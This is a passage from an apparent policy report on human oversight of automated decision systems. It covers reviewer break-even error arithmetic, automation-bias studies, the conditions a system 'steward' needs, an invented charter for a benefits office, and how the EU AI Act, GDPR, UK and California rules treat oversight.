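Dratsch's radiologists also had independent evidence, the mammogram itself, but a mammogram takes skill to interpret, while a record of earlier calls is fairly easy to read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

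### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who catches many errors can still lower accuracy by changing correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 10,000 yes-or-no outputs and 200 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 80 errors, but also changes 5% of the 9,800 correct ones, which adds 490. The total is now 570 errors, nearly three times as many as without a reviewer.

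The reviewer breaks even when the errors added equal the errors removed. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, then at break-even:

f × (1 − e) = d × e, so f = d × e / (1 − e)

In the example, f = 0.60 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.2%. Even a reviewer who found every error would do net harm if they wrongly changed more than about 2% of the correct outputs. The table applies the formula to systems with different error rates, again assuming 10,000 outputs and a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors.

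| Share of outputs wrong | Errors with no reviewer | Errors left if the reviewer wrongly changes 5% | Break-even rate of wrongful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 518 | 0.3% |
| 2% | 200 | 570 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 850 | 6.7% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,550 | 25.7% |

A reviewer who greatly improves a poor system's decisions makes a good system's decisions worse, so if an agency improves its model without changing its review process, reviewers who were useful can start adding errors.

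This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan, a reviewer who orders many scans may still be worth having. In the example, the reviewer does more good than harm if an uncorrected error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrongful change (490 divided by 120).

A recent study of doctors and a medical chatbot allows the same calculation with real decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions on skin disease. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

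CORA was right in 644 of the study's 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians avoided 31 of its 92 errors but ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, a wrongful-change rate of 10.4%. The break-even rate was 4.8%. CORA clearly helped the physicians, but they would have scored even higher by accepting all its answers.

An essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, generalises from results like this. It argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. Exam-style questions favour that conclusion because the software has all the information the physician has. On a hospital ward or a child welfare hotline, the reviewer may have information that the system lacks. Some reviewers are also better than others. *Man and machine* cites evidence that a subset of judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, so an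 organisation might do better to let only its best reviewers override the algorithm. It would first have to identify them, and a later section covers ways of testing reviewers.

### What makes detection better or worse

Having enough time helps reviewers catch errors, though the effect is hard to separate from those of workload and experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, lists time pressure among the factors that can lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions or examine outputs too little. Extra time helps most when the reviewer has something to check the output against.

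Whatever reviewers check a system's answer against should be independent of the system. Green cites evidence that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the advice. The physicians who used CORA did this, but the citations that came with its answers could still mislead them. When a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the most plausible errors may simply have come with the most convincing sources. Even so, evidence selected by a system is a poor check on that system.

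A second opinion from other software may be a better check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9. Other models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

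Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. That helps only if someone tells them about the mistake, and in many jobs nobody does. A benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim may not find out unless the claimant appeals.

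The rarity of errors may be the hardest condition to change. In the experiments with planted errors, 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong at the stage when errors appeared, far more than most organisations would tolerate in a working system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial under more realistic conditions, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Twelve cases met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That low number is reassuring about the system, but it does not show how many of the 120 errors the pathologists corrected.

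When errors are rare, reviewers also get little practice at spotting them and have good reason to trust the system. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer sees an average of 49 correct outputs for each wrong one. That is nearly five times as many as the run of correct suggestions Dratsch and colleagues used to gain radiologists' trust.

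## What must an organisation give a steward for the role to be real?

A steward needs a working way to stop the system, enough information to know when to stop it, time and attention for the job, and no strong reason to ignore problems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it and the person knows about both, is able to take the action and wants to.

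Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An organisation therefore cannot make a steward morally responsible just by adding their name to a chart, because a steward who could not stop the model is not morally responsible for what it did. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the system. The argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues leave it to later research to find out which working conditions help in practice.

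The example here is the benefits office from an earlier section, where a model screens 2,000 claims a day and flags about 210 for two officers to decide.

### Power to stop the system

Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice and report problems to the provider. The steward of the benefits model needs more than that, because disregarding one flag leaves the other 209 in place. The office must give the steward written authority to suspend the model and a technical way to do so without the provider's help.

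Some organisations give overseers only "pseudo-options", which look like influence but change nothing. Examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where nobody acts on what the overseer does. In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide. Its example is Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

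Another assumption on the list is that operators have adequate means to override a system. In the Polish job centres described earlier, some local managers discouraged or banned clerks from changing the profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. The clerks' low override rate may therefore reflect these orders as much as trust in the program.

Missing authority seems to be common. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For economic and social harms, such as those from biased risk scores, people mostly had some practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For vehicles and robots, people mostly lacked a way to intervene. Because the database collects harms, it probably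 leaves out many systems that somebody stopped in time, so 80% may be too high for AI systems in general.

### Knowledge and attention

Epistemic access means knowing enough to choose well, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would cause. The benefits steward needs daily totals, the results of appeals, and notice of any change to the software or its data. The steward also needs an estimate of how many payments would be late if the model stopped. If an office buys its model and the provider holds the logs, the contract has to guarantee access to them.

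The EDPS warns that operators may not know what to do. In the Basque Country, police and judges using a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner reportedly often lacked enough training to interpret its results. The EDPS wants training to include examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them. It also rejects the assumption that explanations improve oversight, because they mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal when a system cannot handle a case.

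Self-control is the ability to settle on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS also lists the assumption that operators are able to do the task. A steward who reads totals once a day is less likely to be distracted by boredom than by other work. An officer given the title on top of a full caseload will check the totals when there is time, and may not check them at all in a busy week.

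Stewards can easily waste their time if nobody has defined their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities.

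### Reasons to look away

A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Conflicting duties can undermine these intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both pick the best candidates for interview and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable.

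Performance targets can have the same effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, their targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many processed notices without proper review. The EDPS uses the case to reject the assumption that operators will have the right intentions.

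Sterz and colleagues expect that a duty to justify decisions will make overseers more attentive. But if only overrides require a report, overseers may stop overriding. A benefits office, for example, can avoid this by asking the steward for written reasons after each warning, whether the steward suspends the model or leaves it running.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to give people control but don't. Its list of what reviewers need resembles the four conditions but adds organisational protection. The conditions may also depend on one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. A steward without power may similarly stop trying to understand the system.

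The EDPS also rejects three other assumptions: that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected, that they will pass unusual cases to a person, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The benefits office should therefore decide in advance which claims the model must pass to an officer, such as those with conflicting income records. It should also test the model before use as thoroughly as if there were no steward.

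### Layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that separates this work into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer includes the work the AI system takes part in, the people who do that work and their organisation. The oversight layer includes the people who watch over the work, their tools and the rules they follow. Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three parts, which the table applies to the benefits office.

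| Oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The two officers | Each flagged claim | Override the flag and report patterns to the steward |
| Systemic | The steward | Totals, error rates and appeals over days or weeks | Suspend or restrict the model, change procedures, ask the provider for a repair |
| Compliance | Legal and data protection staff | Whether the office meets its legal and contractual duties | Require corrections |

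Stewardship is mostly systemic oversight. In all three parts, people monitor the work, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor again to see what changed. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this cycle with software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a false alarm judges the danger to the patient, overrides the output and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients. If the pattern is worrying, a governance committee may limit the software to certain groups of patients. A clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

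Oversight can fail at any stage. The overseers may never receive the warning sign, or may overlook or misread it. Someone who reads it correctly may lack permission to act, or may find the drawbacks of acting too great at that moment.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template in which an organisation records its tasks, people, powers and procedures for each part. They completed it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could diffuse between two designated overseers. The completed form does not resolve this, because a technician and a compliance officer can each stop the software that scores job interviews at their own discretion. Since Gaube and colleagues filled in the forms themselves, these cases show that the template is usable but do not test whether it improves oversight.

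### A charter for the benefits office

An organisation can begin by listing its automated decision systems, including bought software and simple rules in spreadsheets. For each system, it names a steward and a deputy and records who may suspend the system and who may reverse the suspension. It sets thresholds for review, supplies logs and staff time, and prepares a fallback. It also shields the steward from output targets and sets a date for deciding whether to keep the system. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats much of this as a manager's job, since someone must decide who may start which intervention and under what conditions.

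The results can fit on one page. The names and numbers in this charter are invented.

| Item | Charter for the claim-screening model |
|---|---|
| Steward | Helen Marsh, two days a week, with no casework. Deputy: Daniel Osei. |
| Power | The steward, or the deputy in her absence, may suspend the model, or its use for one type of claim, without anyone's approval. |
| Suspend within one hour | The model flags more than 420 claims in a day, or one of its data sources fails or changes without notice. |
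| Review within two working days | The model flags more than 250 claims in a day, or three people (officers, claimants or their advisers) report the same fault within a week. |
| Review within five working days | Over five days, the model flags one group more than 1.25 times as often as another and the gap exceeds three standard errors. Or a monthly recheck of 100 refusals finds more than five wrong. |
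| Escalation | If the steward does not respond to a one-hour trigger within 30 minutes, the deputy takes over. If neither has acted after an hour, the duty manager suspends the model. A missed review deadline goes to the chief executive the next working day. |
| Evidence | The steward receives daily totals by group and type of claim, all appeal results, and five days' notice of changes from the provider. |
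| Records | After every trigger, the steward records what she did and why, even if she left the model running. |
| Fallback | Officers check 210 randomly chosen claims a day. The office pays the rest on time. |
| Restart | The steward restarts the model after recording the cause, testing the repair on last month's claims and listing past refusals to reopen. Only the chief executive may restart it against her advice, and must send written reasons to internal audit. |
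| Protection | The head of internal audit assesses her work as steward. She has no targets for savings or speed. |
| End date | The model stops on 31 December 2027 unless the steward and the chief executive both agree to renew it. |

### How the triggers work

A threshold should be high enough that chance seldom reaches it. On an average day the model flags 210 of 2,000 claims, or 10.5%. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is:

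√(2,000 × 0.105 × 0.895) ≈ 13.7

A total of 250 is therefore about 2.9 standard deviations above average, which chance alone would produce about once in two years. Real totals also vary with the weekday and the season, and people soon ignore a trigger that goes off every week, so the office should collect several months of figures before it chooses a threshold.

At the rates given earlier, 9% for group A and 12% for group B, the group trigger would fire in the first week. The trigger gives smaller groups less protection. If a group made only 500 claims in five days, the model would have to flag nearly 14% of them before the gap from a large group's 9% exceeded three standard errors. The steward should therefore also combine several weeks of figures for small groups.

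For the monthly recheck, a colleague decides 100 refused claims again without seeing the first decision. If 2% of all refusals are wrong, the trigger will go off by chance about once in five years. If 5% are wrong, it will go off in only about four months out of ten, and if 10% are wrong, in about 94 months out of 100. A larger sample would detect smaller problems sooner, but every 100 files take about five hours to recheck.

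Perez asks four questions about stopping an automated system: what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The office's triggers address the last question by including reports from claimants and their advisers, who may notice a fault before it shows in the totals. These reports prompt a review, but the steward decides whether to suspend the system, because outsiders may mistake a correct but unwelcome refusal for a fault.

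Because the model keeps running when its steward does nothing, the duty manager's instruction makes an hour of silence end in suspension.

### Stopping, restarting and retiring

Checking all 2,000 claims by hand at three minutes each would take 100 hours a day, nearly ten times the officers' current workload. During a suspension, officers could instead check a random sample of 210 claims a day. This would catch only about a tenth of the fraud, but it would give the steward the independent measure of risk needed to compare groups fairly. A fallback may not need to do much. According to Gaube and colleagues, many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

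Rules for restarting a model are easy to forget. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume. Without such rules, the office might restart the model to clear a growing backlog before the fault was fixed. For a serious fault, it could use the "four-eyes" principle that the EDPS recommends for critical decisions, with two people assessing the repair and neither knowing the other's opinion. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* adds that an organisation should later check whether the return to normal took too long or came too soon.

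There is still work to do after a system is retired. *AI Debris* (2026) criticises governance frameworks for treating shutdown as a merely technical process when the effects of a failed system can outlast it. In the benefits office, wrongful refusals would remain in claimants' files after the model was shut down. The steward's job should continue until the office has corrected those refusals, and someone must keep the logs for later appeals.

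The steward also needs protection when she uses her power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites Toyota's "andon cord", which lets any assembly-line worker stop the whole factory without fear of punishment. It also argues that reviews should judge a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time. A steward who suspends the model for good reasons and later finds no fault would then not have to fear that her own records would be used against her.

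### One person or a committee?

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision about an AI system, because they believe responsibility can be lost when a committee decides. They write mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, but make the same demand of organisations that use it. Recording a name keeps the decision traceable, but they do not want one person to be blamed for a whole institution's failure.

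Members of a committee can each expect someone else to act. Perez describes an extreme case of this problem, in which everyone had the power to stop a machine. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing trapped him. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Such inaction is unusual. In a study Perez cites, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Committee members also have an assigned duty, which the riders did not.

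A committee may suit the role better than one person, who is unlikely to understand the statistics, the software and the rules on benefits equally well. A proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, presented by the EDPS, includes collective decisions to reduce individual bias, though they do not guarantee competence. Oversight is also less disrupted when one committee member resigns than when a sole expert does.

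However, a group that meets monthly cannot respond within an hour. The office could have a committee set the thresholds and review the steward's decisions, but give the steward alone the power to suspend the model. For slower decisions, such as whether to renew the model for another year, a committee's range of knowledge matters more than speed.

### Inside the business unit or independent of it?

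A steward who works in the benefits unit hears about problems early. If the form for reporting income changes, the officers at the next desk will mention it. An independent steward may not learn of it until the totals change, and staff may be reluctant to confide in someone they see as an inspector.

But the unit's managers also set the steward's workload and influence her career. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision should not depend on that decision going through. The hiring and lending experiment described earlier partly supports this concern. According to the EDPS, employees in the experiment tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

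Laux's proposal includes fixed terms or rotation for people in oversight roles, to keep them from adopting the interests of those they oversee. But each time the steward changes, the office loses some knowledge of how the model behaves.

The invented charter keeps Marsh in the unit but has internal audit assess her work as steward. This is a compromise, since her colleagues can still make life unpleasant for her after a suspension. In a larger organisation with many models, a separate team may be better, even though it loses daily contact with the unit, if it has direct access to the logs and does not rely on the unit to report its own faults.

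### Power to stop or only to recommend?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control includes the power to stop a system, not just to recommend stopping it. Ofqual's advisory group illustrates the danger of relying on advice. Delay is also a problem, because the model screens another 2,000 claims each day a recommendation goes unanswered.

The argument for letting a steward only recommend a stop is that stopping a system can also do harm. A benefits office that suspends a sound model lets some fraud through, and an overcautious steward might do this often. The chief executive answers for the whole service and may know of consequences that the steward does not. Perez therefore wants rules on stopping to cover the risk of stopping too much as well as too little. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so trained operators must shut the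 process down in a set order.

How much power the steward holds alone should depend on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. In the benefits office, suspending the model for a day or two does little harm and is easy to reverse, whereas a wrongful refusal can leave someone without money for rent. That favours letting the steward stop the model first and explain afterwards, with the chief executive able to reverse the decision in writing. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, the steward should instead have the power to start a planned shutdown or switch to a safer mode.

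The office should not judge a steward by the number of suspensions, because that would encourage needless ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything, more informative. They also regard a power to stop as unproven until someone has used or tested it. A later section covers drills for testing it.

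## What does the law require organisations to assign?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a steward. From December 2027, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, and will have to suspend any system that proves dangerous. Data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California mostly deal with whether a person took part in a particular decision, which concerns case reviewers rather than stewards. None of these laws gives a steward a legal right to stop a system against the employer's wishes.

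The AI Act's oversight rules apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems for listed uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV sorting, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples. The second is systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. If a benefits office in the EU used the claim-screening model from earlier sections, the model would probably belong to the first group, which includes systems for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, so a two-line rule that staff wrote themselves would normally fall outside it.

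### What the provider must build

Article 14, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to do the five things in the table, which gives an example of each from the benefits office.

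| What overseers must be able to do | Example | Mainly useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | See that the model has flagged 420 claims when it usually flags 210 | Steward |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Notice that they have agreed with every flag this week | Case reviewer |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a flag means "check this claim" and not "this is fraud" | Both |
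| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Pay a flagged claim | Case reviewer |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Switch off the model and start the fallback | Steward |

Providers must supply these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a particular system needs less. The item on automation bias is also weak, because Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, which persists after training and explicit warnings, as an earlier section explained. Providers do not have to show that overseers catch errors.

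The Act requires case reviewers only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for police, border, migration or asylum work, where a false match can be among the most harmful.

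### What the deployer must assign

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a stop button is of little use if nobody is allowed to press it.

Article 26 covers much of what a steward needs, as described in the earlier section on working conditions. Authority is part of causal power, and competence and training are part of epistemic access. But Article 26 does not require anything like the fourth condition, fitting intentions. A deployer may assign oversight to a manager whose bonus depends on how many claims the model processes, as long as the manager is competent and has authority.

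The article also doesn't specify what the authority must allow overseers to do. Either permission to override single outputs or permission to suspend the whole system would fit the wording. Deployers also remain free to organise their own staff, so the benefits office could name its two officers as the overseers and give nobody Helen Marsh's job as steward.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority without undue delay. The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product safety law, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An unfair pattern in 2,000 claims a day could reach that level without any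 officer seeing it, so an office where no one reads the totals could break the law without knowing.

The legal duty to suspend is narrower than the power in Marsh's charter. She may stop the model when it flags twice the usual number of claims, before anyone knows whether people are at risk. The Act requires suspension only at the higher threshold, and the duty falls on the office as an organisation. Article 26 does not specify who decides, what fallback to use or when the office may restart the model.

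Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules. Breaching the rules on high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026).

Article 27 will also require some deployers to assess a stand-alone high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This applies to most public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe in writing how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises, including their internal governance and complaints procedure. They must also send the results to the authority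 and update the assessment when circumstances change. The assessment resembles the one-page charter in the previous section, but it does not have to name anyone.

### When the duties start

The duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

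Some deployers had also fallen behind. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations.

The amending regulation does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it does change some related rules. Under the old Article 4, all providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. However, Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

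By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing law on regulated products already protects people at least as well. In those cases it may limit the provider's duties, including the oversight duties in Article 14, but not the duties in Article 26.

The amendment moves AI in machinery out of the main part of the Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The provisions to carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. A factory robot will therefore need a way for people to oversee it, but the AI Act will not oblige the factory to assign anyone to do so. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap.

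The treatment of older systems matters more for most organisations. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The recitals extend this to later copies of the same type and model. An employer could buy a CV-sorting program in 2029 and owe none of the duties in Article 26 if the provider sold the first copy in 2027 and has not changed the design since. Few programs stay the same for that long, but nobody can yet be sure which updates count as significant.

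Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the systems have not changed. A benefits office that already uses its model in December 2026 could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before the Act requires anyone to oversee it.

### Guidance and the technical standard

Deployers still have little official help in deciding what "authority" or "support" means. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they mainly explain which systems are high-risk. They were open for comment until 23 June and will not be binding (Lewis Silkin, *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems*, 2026). The Commission also planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with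 clear guidelines*. The July amendment legally requires guidance on Article 26, whereas the original text provided for guidance only on neighbouring articles.

The technical standard on human oversight is further along. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Once the EU has formally recognised a European standard, a provider's system is presumed to comply with the law if the provider follows that standard.

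The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. It also covers how quickly a person must react, what to do when nobody could react in time, and how to test for automation bias. Testing would go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of this bias.

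The standard is written for providers, but it could shape the steward's job too. One part covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and another covers the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow. A provider could, for instance, require someone to review the totals every week. The draft also includes a periodic review of who is assigned to oversight, which might reveal that a steward has left and not been replaced.

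### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automated processing includes simple rules as well as machine learning. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

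An organisation can avoid this restriction by adding a case reviewer, but it cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules that way. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a person's involvement does not change the purpose of the system or the area in which an organisation uses it. If the benefits office has officers decide every flagged claim, it may avoid Article 22, but it still has to oversee the model under the AI Act.

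The EU's highest court made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend.

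The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, people would have no effective protection, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the bank could not explain the score.

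The judgment makes the reviewer's actual behaviour legally important, because the score may still count as the decision if the person at the bank nearly always follows it. The court did not specify how much reliance is "strong", and a low override rate alone would be ambiguous evidence. The case also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less clear how far the reasoning extends to a benefits office that builds and uses its own model.

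### What makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful

European regulators accept human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture. In their joint guidelines, they warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to turn this into practical criteria in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which groups them under four headings.

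| Heading | What the organisation should consider |
|---|---|
| Human | Whether reviewers can weigh all relevant factors, use their own judgement and have the competence to do so |
| Technology and design | Automation bias and algorithm aversion, the interface, the amount and order of data, the effect of routine |
| Process | When the review happens, the workload, the reviewer's authority and support |
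| Governance | How the organisation introduces the review, trains reviewers, and tests and monitors the results |

The regulator's examples show that it expects reviewers to consider facts an algorithm can miss. An algorithm may flag an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. It may mark down a warehouse worker for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. If reviewers have no discretion to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated, even though a person signed it.

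Reviewers can have that room and still face pressure not to use it. In another example, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The Dutch regulator considers that interests like the intermediary's can hinder meaningful intervention. Article 26 of the AI Act does not address such motives.

The regulator warns that people have biases too and can handle some factors less well than an algorithm. The draft is not a checklist, and the regulator cautions that a long list of questions about the reviewer can hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully someone reviews it. The draft's last heading comes close to stewardship, because someone other than the reviewers has to test whether the review works. But those tests cover the review, and the draft includes no request for a person who can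 suspend the algorithm.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by solely automated means without relying on one of the old exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether there was such involvement, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

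In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. So the reviewer often gets involved only after the decision, and only when the person affected asks. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

California's definition is more exact. The state's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

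- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, together with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

The Cigna doctors described earlier, who had no time to read the files, would probably meet the first and third conditions but fail the second. A benefits officer who reads every file carefully but rarely notices the model's errors would meet all three, because the definition does not require reviewers to be accurate. Meeting all three conditions also takes the technology outside the rules, so the business no longer has to give people the notices and opt-outs the rules require. Under California's rules, as under the GDPR, organisations therefore benefit from adding a reviewer whether or not that reviewer improves the decisions.

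### Colorado and the voluntary texts

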